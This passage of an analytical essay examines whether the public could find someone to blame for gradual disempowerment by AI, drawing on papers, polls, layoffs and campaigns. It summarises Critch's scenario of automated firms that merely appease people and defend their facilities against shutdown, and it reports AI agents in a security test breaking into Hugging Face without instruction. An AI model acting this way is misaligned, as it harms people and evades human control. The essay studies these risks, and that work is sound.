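In the automated country described at the start, no single decision would matter as much as Uribe's third term. Blame alone may not make the difference, though, because people who resist backsliding have other advantages that often come with a visible opponent. They usually know when the next election is. Opposition parties already have candidates, donors and seats in the legislature, and courts can strike down a law. Above all, people know the remedy is to remove the leader from office. Voters who disagree about why a president is dangerous can still vote against him on the same day, whereas the thousand protesters with five targets did not agree on what to do.

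These advantages seem to explain some of the results better than blame does. Hungary's opposition faced the same opponent for 16 years and won when it had a more attractive party. Colombia's opposition still had an independent court. Critics in El Salvador faced a highly visible leader, but his party had replaced the judges and the older parties were discredited.

Protest can help people use these institutions. The Crowd Counting Consortium notes that places with more protesters in 2009 and 2017 tended to give the opposition party more votes in the following midterms. Protesters may have persuaded their neighbors, or those places may already have been turning against the government.

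Voting a party out is sometimes an incomplete remedy. After PiS lost its majority in 2023, its ally President Andrzej Duda stayed in office until August 2025 and obstructed the new government's attempts to reform the courts. Elections also do not always decide who governs. In Venezuela in 2024, Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, kept power despite strong evidence that he had lost the vote.

The second step holds in a weaker form, because backsliding nearly always has a leader or party whom opponents can name. But whether most citizens blame that leader depends heavily on the leader's popularity and their own party loyalty, and even widespread blame may not produce an effective coalition. Backsliding therefore differs from AI more clearly in who is visible and what people can demand than in how many people would be angry.

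The automated country would also have elections and courts, at least at first, but its citizens might not know what to ask of them. If they resisted less than people resist a would-be autocrat, the lack of a known remedy could explain this as much as the lack of someone to blame. El Salvador suggests another possible reason. Many Salvadorans knew who was removing checks on power and accepted it in return for safer streets. People who value what AI does for them might accept a similar trade, even if they could name the company responsible.

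## Whether AI-driven disempowerment has no one to oppose

People can value what AI does for them, as many Salvadorans valued safer streets, and still want to hold someone responsible for what they lose because of it. According to the third step of the argument from the missing opponent, they will not find anyone. One way to test this claim is to look for someone to blame in each of the ways people might lose influence.

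*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes who would adopt AI in the economy, culture and the state, and why. It gives enough detail for others to sort these people by how much they are to blame, though it does not do so itself.

| | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How people lose influence** | Firms replace workers and managers, so people earn less and have less to spend or withhold | AI systems make and select more of what people read and watch, and become people's companions | Governments automate offices, courts and police, and live on taxes from AI companies |
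| **Contributors** | Employers, investors, shoppers, workers who stop training for jobs they expect to lose | Media companies, platforms, artists, chatbot users | Ministers, officials, armies, rival countries, voters who want better services |
| **Who benefits** | Owners of AI companies and other capital, customers | Platforms, AI companies, users who get cheap entertainment and patient company | Leaders, security agencies, people who use public services |
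| **Possible culprits** | Companies that cut jobs, legislators who tax labor more heavily than machines | Companies that design AI to hold people's attention | Ministers who approve a system, companies that sell it |
| **Possible problem-solvers** | Legislatures, tax and competition authorities | AI companies, media regulators | Legislatures, courts, voters while elections still matter |
| **Closest of Stone's causal stories** | Complex, partly inadvertent | Complex, partly accidental | Inadvertent, sometimes intentional |

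### Employers, chatbots and ministers

Pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy provides what people want largely because people earn money by working and choose how to spend it. AI could weaken this connection without anyone intending it, and a firm that automates to keep up with its rivals is hard to blame.

Besides competition, the law also gives employers a reason to automate. They must pay social contributions for human workers and obey rules on minimum wages and safety, while few such costs apply to AI systems. Legislatures probably wrote those rules without thinking of AI, so in Stone's terms this part of the cause is inadvertent. If legislators learn that the rules speed up job losses and keep the rules anyway, they will be in much the same position as the agency that renews its permits for a dying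 river.

In the economy, the harm may be harder to see than the culprit. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer through benefits or investments while machines make a growing share of economic decisions. Someone whose income has doubled may not feel injured. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. They would certainly notice that, but perhaps only after losing most of their influence.

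The best example of a change that nobody planned is cultural. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so text about Sydney ended up in the training data for later models. Other companies' models then took on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The journalists and most of the users did nothing wrong. Even so, there is someone to solve the problem, because AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney from coming back.

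Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural loss is the most dangerous kind because it conceals itself. Someone who cannot find work knows it, but if a culture changes what people want, they may never feel they have lost anything. The response would then stall at the naming stage, before anyone looked for a culprit. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it is probably too strong. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, society has slowly and painfully become aware of online radicalization and social media addiction, so people can sometimes notice that a technology is changing what they want.

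Sahoo also expects citizens to notice when their votes stop counting, which seems optimistic. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Voters could miss the change because they would see the usual campaigns and politicians.

Of the three areas, though, the state is where it is easiest to find someone to blame. Governments have some innocent reasons to automate, such as processing claims faster, but they may also want officials who cannot refuse an order. An AI system under a government's control does not take bribes, build up its own following or object on principle, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this to appeal to governments that put control first. A minister who buys a system for that reason intends at least part of the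 disempowerment. The SyRI case showed that campaigners can sue a ministry even if few people have heard of the system it runs. But the state is both the culprit and the main institution for fixing the problem, so campaigners may have to ask a government to give back power that it wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing laws and attitudes, as an example of how companies can use their profits to shape politics and culture. The example fits poorly with a harm that has no opponent, because the campaign against tobacco companies was one of the most successful in public health. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that disempowerment doesn't require a deliberate scheme, so some of those involved could still behave badly as it happens.

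The third step is therefore plausible if it means that no single agent would be responsible for most of the loss, but much weaker if it means that campaigners would have no one to accuse of anything. Even if nobody caused the whole loss, it may be possible to say who automated a particular court or fought a particular law, so Thompson's advice to describe a harm narrowly applies here.

### The production web

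In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to imagine a catastrophe that no one in particular causes. His scenario begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost every industry adopts it.

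In Critch's "production web" scenario, the most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and eventually need nothing from anyone outside the group. Their human employees leave with generous retirement packages, and the public gets plenty of very cheap goods. Even the companies' directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human survival, their facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

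Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. The software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. Banks are too slow for the production web in one version but automate and join it in another. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. People may change places along the way, and anyone who stops to look in a shop window will hurry to catch up, but the group still gets there.

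He gives two explanations of the catastrophe and considers them compatible. One is that many agents each played a significant part and none was primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure to produce gradually pushed people out.

A smaller invented case shows why such pressure is hard to fight one company at a time. Ten delivery firms each charge $100 for a job that costs them $95. One of them buys software that replaces its dispatchers and cuts its costs to $87, then lowers its price to $94. A rival that matches this price without the software will lose a dollar on every job, so the other nine soon buy it too. The dispatchers organize a boycott and drive the first firm out of business. Its customers go to the other nine, which use the same software, so no dispatcher gets a job back.

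The dispatchers had a culprit but still needed someone who could solve the problem. A law requiring every firm to employ human dispatchers would at least stop the ten firms from undercutting one another, though a foreign firm might still undercut them all. Critch similarly argues that it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group of walkers to change its plans than to persuade one walker to leave it.

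In the version of the story where banks automate, people petition officials to shut down the production web, but governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. Some of these governments had earlier relaxed their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries then did the same or fell behind. Those decisions can be traced to particular people. The courts are little help either, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, who are enjoying very low prices.

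Critch wrote this story to have no villain, but the public in it still fails mainly because it depends on the companies and acts too late, not because it has no one to make demands of. Because the story is fiction, it cannot show what people would really do.

### Four other reasons for weak resistance

Dependence is one of several reasons people might resist gradual disempowerment only weakly. Weak resistance from any of these causes could be mistaken for the effect of a missing opponent.

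People may welcome each step toward disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or values, or in which users handed over personal decisions. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and followed instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. These ratings record only how people felt at the time, and romantic advice is very different from political power. Still, they suggest that people can like an interaction that weakens their judgment.

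The victims are also users, so they may blame themselves. Some people in the same study regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. In one comment, a user said "I should have listened to my own intuition", without blaming the software or the company. Users may also find it hard to stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may eventually be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the courts.

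People may lose the leverage they get from work and taxes. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the automated state to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees with them but doubts that taxes matter so much. He puts more weight on the system's continuing need for people to do the work and on their ability to rebel.

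Finally, states may become better at suppressing protest. AI could help police predict unrest and stop it early. It could also replace the soldiers and officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, a risk even dictators have to consider.

To see which of these obstacles depend on the lack of a visible opponent, suppose a court case reveals that the head of one AI company foresaw the whole process years ago and deliberately hurried it along. The story is on every front page, and everyone knows whom to blame.

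If an AI maker's wrongdoing were exposed, some people would stop welcoming AI so readily. Smokers enjoyed cigarettes too, and the tobacco industry's internal papers still did it great damage. Others, like Bukele's supporters, might still prefer what they got in return. Users would probably blame themselves less, as drivers could after learning that Exxon had spread doubt about climate science. But they would depend on AI just as much, since a hospital with no surgeons left, for example, could not turn off its machines.

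Knowing who the culprit is would not restore people's leverage. A worker whom nobody needs cannot strike, even if she knows who made her unnecessary. Knowing would not weaken the police either, and it could make protest more dangerous if the culprit had influence over the police.

The loss of leverage and the suppression of protest are separate from the lack of a visible opponent, and they could be enough to defeat resistance on their own. But they become serious only late in the process. Today most governments still depend on taxes from working people, and humans still staff the police. If vague blame leads people to wait, the main harm may be that they start to resist only after they have lost the means to do so. The four-step argument does not address this delay, because it concerns only how strong resistance will be.

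### Loyalists and radicals

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would lose influence to AI without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat society as a passive recipient of technology. They include many feedback loops that worsen the loss of influence, but hardly any in which people notice it and push back. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues mention conflict only in passing and assume that an AI-equipped security force would deal with it.

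His main historical examples are the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the later Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines. He acknowledges that neither had much lasting effect, but both show that workers can organize against a change that many separate employers are making. He adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier victims of automation.

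Jedlička then describes how the process could create its own opponents. Some people would come to depend on AI for their livelihoods, including employees of AI companies, service firms and the businesses that provide their infrastructure. With the owners of those companies, they could form a rich and powerful bloc of "AI-loyalists". Others would experience AI mostly as the loss of a job or of control over their lives. Unless governments compensated or protected them, they might form a movement of "anti-AI radicals", who would define themselves against the loyalists.

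If he is right, the third step is wrong about most of the process, because the harm would have an opponent once enough people had started to profit from it. Simon and Klandermans thought people acquire a political identity in a similar way, but the tenants in the cold building had a landlord to blame, while the radicals would be blaming peers who were better off. A nurse who keeps her job because she works well with AI did not take anyone else's. Attacking her would clearly be misattribution, and it might leave the companies and legislators alone.

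Jedlička regards his historical comparisons as aids to thinking, not as predictions, and he offers no evidence that the two blocs are forming. People also do not always fit into just one bloc. The translator who lost half her income may use AI to edit her work, have a pension invested in AI companies and have a son who works for one.

He makes a more important point in a footnote about layoffs. He writes that their actual cause, whether AI or something else such as a bad business decision, matters less than "who or what the public comes to regard as responsible". This reflects an old idea in sociology that people act on their interpretation of a situation, so even a false interpretation can have real consequences. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail.

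The footnote is right about whether people will protest. A company that blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway may therefore help create a movement against AI. But Brutger and Guisinger's experiment suggests that new blame may do little to change the policies people support. Whether a protest does any good also still depends on the true cause. If weak sales caused the layoffs, limiting AI will not bring back the jobs.

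Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, contrary to the charge that they forgot about conflict. They describe them as a last resort that has long forced governments to pay attention, and they expect them to become less effective. A state that no longer needs people's cooperation has less to fear from their refusal, and one with good enough surveillance can act before a protest grows. Jedlička partly concedes this, accepting that the authorities might suppress an uprising and that this could strengthen the existing order for decades, or even permanently.

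The reply explains weak resistance better at the end of the process than at the beginning. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require governments to automate the police before companies automate office work. If office jobs go first, millions of angry people could face a state that still needs their taxes and whose police have unemployed relatives. To explain weak resistance at that stage, they would have to rely on other parts of their account, such as people's satisfaction with AI or companies' influence over public opinion.

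David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he often hears a related objection, that society will not let things get that far. He responds that competitive pressure will push society there. This explains well why a firm or a country might give in to that pressure despite protests at home, but it does not show that the protests would be small.

People may also act before the harm arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society, caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, that is large enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. If that happened, people would be resisting while they still had jobs, votes and money. They would need to find an opponent before they had been harmed, and might choose one based on warnings or rumors, so they could choose the wrong one.

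### Who would defend the harm

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson gives a reason to see a missing opponent as an advantage for campaigners, rather than the disadvantage it has seemed so far. He compares gradual disempowerment with two sudden dangers, a takeover by power-seeking AI systems and a coup by people using AI. In both, powerful agents will be pushing hard to bring the danger about, and by the time it is obvious it may be too late. A gradual loss would give people time to understand the problem as it appeared, and they could use AI to help solve it. Davidson concludes that it may make sense to leave much of the work until later.

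A harm that nobody intends may also have no defenders, which is the advantage McCarthy and Wolfson saw in consensus movements. If a campaign against disempowerment really had no opponent, nobody would spy on it or spend money to defeat it. Davidson points out that in the extreme case where everyone was losing, everyone would have a strong incentive to stop.

Whether people could respond in time depends on how gradual the disempowerment is. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that it could take five to ten years, and thinks people could pass the point of no return sooner than that. The European privacy law GDPR took about four years from proposal to enactment, so legislators might have time for only one or two serious attempts. People also have to recognize the problem before they can respond to it, and if their incomes were rising, that would hide their loss of power. In the discussion below his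 essay, Davidson accepted that AI advisers might not warn people enough if they were heading for a future that they would survive but that was much worse than they could have had.

The larger difficulty is that people may defend what causes a harm without wanting the harm itself. Kulveit and colleagues give three present-day examples. AI companies oppose some regulation to protect their future profits, countries compete to develop AI for its economic and military value, and some people with AI partners try to reduce the stigma attached to such relationships. Each group would have good reason to resist rules that took away what it values, even though none is campaigning for human disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to try harder to get around rules that prevent more valuable uses of AI.

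In the same essay, Davidson tries to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones adapting their products. People come to believe that machines may reasonably pursue their own goals, or that the distant future is not their concern, because these beliefs justify what they are already doing. They treat warnings as personal attacks. Companies stop offering AI that tells the truth about the problem because it makes them look bad. Many people defend the harm, though no one is directing it. Davidson finds the case more convincing than he expected, but still thinks such a large change is unlikely.

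Such a defense might end if the remedy were cheap, as DuPont's did once it expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. Labeling AI companions or keeping a human judge for serious crimes might meet little resistance. A general limit on automation would cost companies, governments and customers a great deal, and they have no obvious substitute.

These defenders would weaken Davidson's argument, but they would also weaken the third step, because a company that lobbies against a limit on automation gives campaigners an opponent to name, sue and picket. The two problems partly offset each other, since people can oppose the harm with little risk if nobody organizes to defend it and have an opponent if somebody does.

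This reasoning does not apply to one important case, the production web, in which competition keeps the process going even if every company would prefer to stop. An executive might sincerely support a limit and still automate next month because her rivals will. Campaigners could persuade all ten delivery firms that the dispatchers deserved to keep their jobs, and the dispatchers could still lose them. Mowshowitz argues that if countries cannot agree to pause AI development, they will find it far harder to agree to restrict AI use, which involves every firm and household. The campaign's main problem here would be getting everyone to act at once, whether or not it had someone to blame.

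Davidson is more hopeful about coordination because he expects relatively few people to be in charge. He cannot see how a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies, with honest AI advisers, would compete until they lost their own power. In the versions of gradual disempowerment he finds more convincing, either AI does not do what its developers want, or a small group of owners, executives and officials ends up with the power everyone else has lost. He considers it about ten times less likely that all humans would lose power even though developers had solved the technical problem of making AI do what they want.

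If a small group did end up with the power, the public would have an opponent it could identify by wealth and office, even if the group's members had never plotted to gain power. They might not be culprits in the strict sense, but they would be the obvious people to make demands of.

One of the paper's authors replied that the people nominally in charge often serve their institutions more than they control them. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, still collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. An AI system that served a ministry might gradually come to act in the name of a minister who had little control over it. Protesters could still target the minister, but removing that person would change very little.

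Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament's wishes. This history suggests that rulers do not usually lose real power without a visible fight. But the English were taking power from a king they could identify, whereas the citizens of an automated country would have to work out whether their ministers still held any.

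## Whom the public and campaigners blame for the effects of AI

Presidents and ministers still have the power to act on AI, and most Americans want them to use it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent too slow.

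These answers measure worry and a wish for action, not blame. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, named no opponent when he told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks taking his job, and that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, did name one, complaining that President Trump opposed regulation and was letting companies do whatever they wanted.

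Few people in the poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. An NBC poll in March had found a similar split, with 20 percent preferring the Republicans and 19 percent the Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2026). Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump had handled AI, though some of them probably disapprove of nearly everything he does. The Associated Press also reports that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that Trump has resisted it because he fears losing ground to China. Campaigners can treat a president who refuses to act as an opponent even if he did not cause the problem.

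### Companies as culprits and as problem-solvers

Questions about companies come closer to measuring blame. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults in May 2026 what AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI for. Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies wanted more power for themselves. Smaller majorities said the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier. Seventy-one percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats thought the companies wanted to replace workers.

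In Stone's terms, most Americans believe an intentional causal story about AI. This counts against the claim that people will blame nobody for what they lose to it. But the pollsters supplied the culprit and the motives, and respondents only had to say yes or no. In Wu's study of the 2016 election, hardly anyone mentioned automation without a prompt. "AI companies" is also a broad category, and the pollsters didn't ask about the employers who decide whether to replace workers.

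In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 55 percent of 6,594 respondents agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should bear financial responsibility for the American jobs it eliminates. Only 24 percent preferred to let the companies profit as much as the market allows. Trump voters also favored the first position, by 46 percent to 30. The question combined a limit on profits with liability for lost jobs, so some respondents may have wanted only one of them.

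Some of this blame probably predates AI. In an earlier survey by the same firm, 64 percent said things in America are rigged for the elite. Gizmodo reported that respondents blamed corporations, but those answers were about the cost of living. People who already distrust big companies may be adding AI to their complaints.

Blue Rose also tested more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One script accused corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits, then promised a new job to anyone who lost theirs to AI. The script offered both a culprit and a remedy, so its success doesn't show which one persuaded viewers. The tests also measured support for a party, which takes much less effort than protesting.

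People also expect employers to help, though they can think companies have a duty to repair a harm without regarding them as villains. In April 2026, 58 percent of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5 percent of their AI investment on displaced workers, compared with 17 percent of corporate leaders, according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026). Sixty-four percent of the public expected advance notice of workforce changes caused by AI, but only 27 percent of the leaders said their companies gave notice of layoffs. Yet 70 percent of the public thought AI would be good for society within five years.

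A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that business leaders should also guide workers, because technology moves too fast for government training programs alone to keep up. Most people in the Associated Press poll wanted the government to protect workers, but two thirds of those in the CBS poll doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately.

The public may not agree on who should regulate AI either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Overall, participants preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but only by about three percentage points. They clearly preferred government when the proposals covered AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference when they covered AI in the workplace. This suggests that people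 are least sure who should solve the problem where they fear for their jobs.

### A rigged system

If people who feel threatened by AI blame those in power, their political views might differ from other people's. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) looked for such differences in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

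Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them were not significantly more likely to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party, and they took a slightly more favorable view of AI's effect on politics. One reason may be that many of them did not expect a disaster. Among workers who expected AI to replace their own job, about half of those who valued work mainly for its purpose, company or status thought AI would make more work available in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those who worked mainly for the money.

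People who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry, by contrast, judged its effect on politics much more harshly. In Britain, the only country where Jacobs asked, they were also more likely to think that the political and economic system was "rigged". A threat to a whole industry gives people a grievance they can share with their colleagues, and Simon and Klandermans considered a shared grievance the first step toward a political identity.

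Blaming a rigged system is still vague, and Javeline found that Russians who spread the blame widely protested less than those who blamed someone in particular. Jacobs also stresses that the results are correlations. People may expect the worst from AI because they already think the system is rigged, rather than the other way around.

### What politicians tell voters

Politicians could make this vague blame more specific, but most talk about AI as something to promote. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify 5,317 speeches about AI and work and classify them, then checked the results against human coding.

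Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2 percent were for investment or wider adoption, 21.8 percent for regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent for training, and 2.3 percent for compensation for workers. Members of governing parties were more favorable to AI than opposition members, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that states have their own reasons to adopt it.

The radical left was the main exception. Roughly nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear position described AI as a threat to work, and regulation was its most common response. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers.

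Radical-right parties presented AI as an opportunity about as often as mainstream conservatives did, even though earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right. These parties may find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries than about limits on employers. Jacobs found no link between fear of losing one's job and voting for them, which may be because they seldom appeal to that fear.

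Chueri and Törnberg classified threats and remedies but not culprits, so their data don't show how often politicians accused a company or an executive. Politicians who spoke in favor of wider adoption probably accused few. In most parliaments, politicians seem to have supported AI more often than they blamed anyone for its effects, and to have offered mainly training courses as a solution. Speeches about AI and work made up less than one percent of the total, so most voters probably heard very few of them. The study ended seven months before the American midterms, and parties may have changed their positions since.

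### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers themselves sometimes blame AI for job cuts. American companies announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as a reason for 55,000 (4.5 percent) of them, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December.

Critics suspect some of these companies of "AI-washing", a term the research firm Forrester has used for wrongly or prematurely attributing layoffs to AI. In February 2026, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign of disruption from AI in employment data (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*). Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, suggested that some companies might not want to blame tariffs for fear of a political reaction. A Forrester analyst quoted in HRD's *US firms accused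 of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* said others had hired too many people during the pandemic.

In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, 59 percent said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to money problems. Only 9 percent said AI had fully replaced any roles, according to People Managing People. A company that cites AI can appear modern to investors while presenting its own decision as the result of progress. In Brutger and Guisinger's experiment, nearly any explanation for a plant closure reduced blame on the company.

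Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he acknowledges that AI does displace some workers (quoted in Fortune). He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, because it shifts blame from the companies that make AI, including his own, to the employers that use it.

Besides real replacement and a false excuse, there is a third possibility, that managers dismiss people because they expect AI to do the work later. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60 percent said they had reduced staff in anticipation of AI, while 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Such expectations often prove too high. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 percent of businesspeople surveyed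 in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce, but a year later only 14 percent reported that it had. A manager who dismisses people too early is fairly easy to blame, because no competitor with better software has yet forced her to do it.

Workers seem unsure whom to blame. In early 2026, Gallup asked people left unemployed by a layoff to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, and only 1 percent named AI or automation as the main cause. James and Pendell point out in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that many gave answers such as restructuring or cost-cutting, which could conceal a decision involving AI. In a later survey by the company Resume Genius, 53 percent of laid-off workers believed AI had played a role, but only 22 percent said their employer had confirmed it (CPA Practice Advisor, *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, 2026).

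The two results are compatible, because a worker can suspect that AI played a part without considering it the main cause. Nearly a third of the people in the second survey had only a suspicion, like residents who think someone is polluting their river but cannot measure the pollution. A law requiring employers to state whether AI replaced a dismissed worker would give people better evidence, if employers answered honestly.

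### What campaigners have chosen to oppose

Campaigners have not waited for certainty about the causes of layoffs. They have chosen several kinds of opponent, most of them for other reasons.

| Campaign | Alleged harm | Opponent | Who could grant the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to data centers | Higher electricity bills, water use, noise | Developers, utilities | Local councils, utility regulators |
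| Strikes and contract fights | Replacement or digital copying of workers, lower pay | Employers | The same employers |
| Protests at AI companies | Danger from ever more capable AI | AI companies | AI companies, governments |
| California's lawsuit | Danger to the public from poor safeguards | OpenAI | A court |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | A threat to humanity from advanced AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | A court |

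Data centers are unusually easy to campaign against because each has an address and an owner, and usually needs a permit that elected officials can refuse on a known date. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted 142 local opposition groups in 24 American states and estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In a poll reported by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern and 21 percent named job losses.

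In August 2025, after residents packed public meetings, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a huge data center complex called Project Blue. The site lay outside the city limits, so the developer went ahead without annexation or the city's water. It switched to a cooling system that needs less water, and in December state regulators approved an agreement to supply the complex with electricity.

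Many such disputes could also be settled with a payment. Just Capital found that 73 percent of corporate leaders would support making data center operators compensate communities for energy costs. Residents who mainly object to their electricity bills might accept compensation, and the data center would still be built.

Strikes have come closer to addressing the replacement of workers by AI. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days, partly over AI. The contract they won does not ban AI, but it prevents studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. Actors who work on video games struck from July 2024 to July 2025 and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of their voices and movements.

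These unions had an advantage over the dispatchers in the example of the ten delivery firms. The writers negotiated with the major studios as a group, so no studio could undercut the others by ignoring the agreement. They also struck while the studios still needed them. But only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and a contract does little for people a company never hires. Creative workers also seem to have had some success in politics. Chueri and Törnberg found that copyright and the protection of creative industries made up the largest share of parliamentary discussion of regulation.

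### Marches, lawsuits and attacks

Some protesters direct their demands at the companies that build AI. On 21 March 2026, they rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to xAI's office to call for a pause in AI development (photograph in Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). The article reports a poll in which 53 percent of Americans feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. Such protests have generally been small; one outside Google DeepMind in London in June 2025 drew about 60 people. Company leaders have since called for a slowdown themselves, but there is no good evidence that protesters persuaded them.

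Lawsuits need far fewer people. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because AI agents in one of the company's security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so the case resembles those that led Matthias to describe a responsibility gap. California seeks to hold the company responsible for its precautions rather than for each action of its agents.

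Four days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five companies in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. As evidence, they cite public warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Tobacco executives, by contrast, had tried to keep what they knew secret. If the court accepts the argument, executives who carry on despite their own warnings will look more like people who knowingly accept a risk and less like people caught up in competition. Neither case had been decided by early December.

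In its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), Public Citizen interpreted surveys as showing strong demand in all parties for a "crackdown" on big technology companies. It cited, for example, a finding that 80 percent of adults wanted rules on AI safety even if they slowed development. But people can want such rules without blaming the companies, just as they can support fire codes without being angry at builders. The memo is better evidence of how campaigners turn worry into blame than of how much the public already blamed the companies.

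Blaming particular people can also put them in danger. In April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. The same month, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, leaving a note that opposed such projects. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Nearly all campaigners use peaceful methods, and the main protest groups condemn violence, but a movement that blames particular people for a diffuse harm cannot fully control what others do to them.

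### Whether these targets fit the harm

None of these campaigns would directly stop people from losing influence as AI replaces them in work and government. Tucson's residents moved a data center out of their city's control, but an insurance company can automate its claims processing with computers in any state. If California wins its case, OpenAI's agents would become safer, which might make employers more willing to rely on them. The writers protected their own jobs, but their contract does not cover the translator whose clients now use AI. Campaigners seem to have found opponents by choosing narrower harms, so people could win many of these fights while gradual disempowerment continued.

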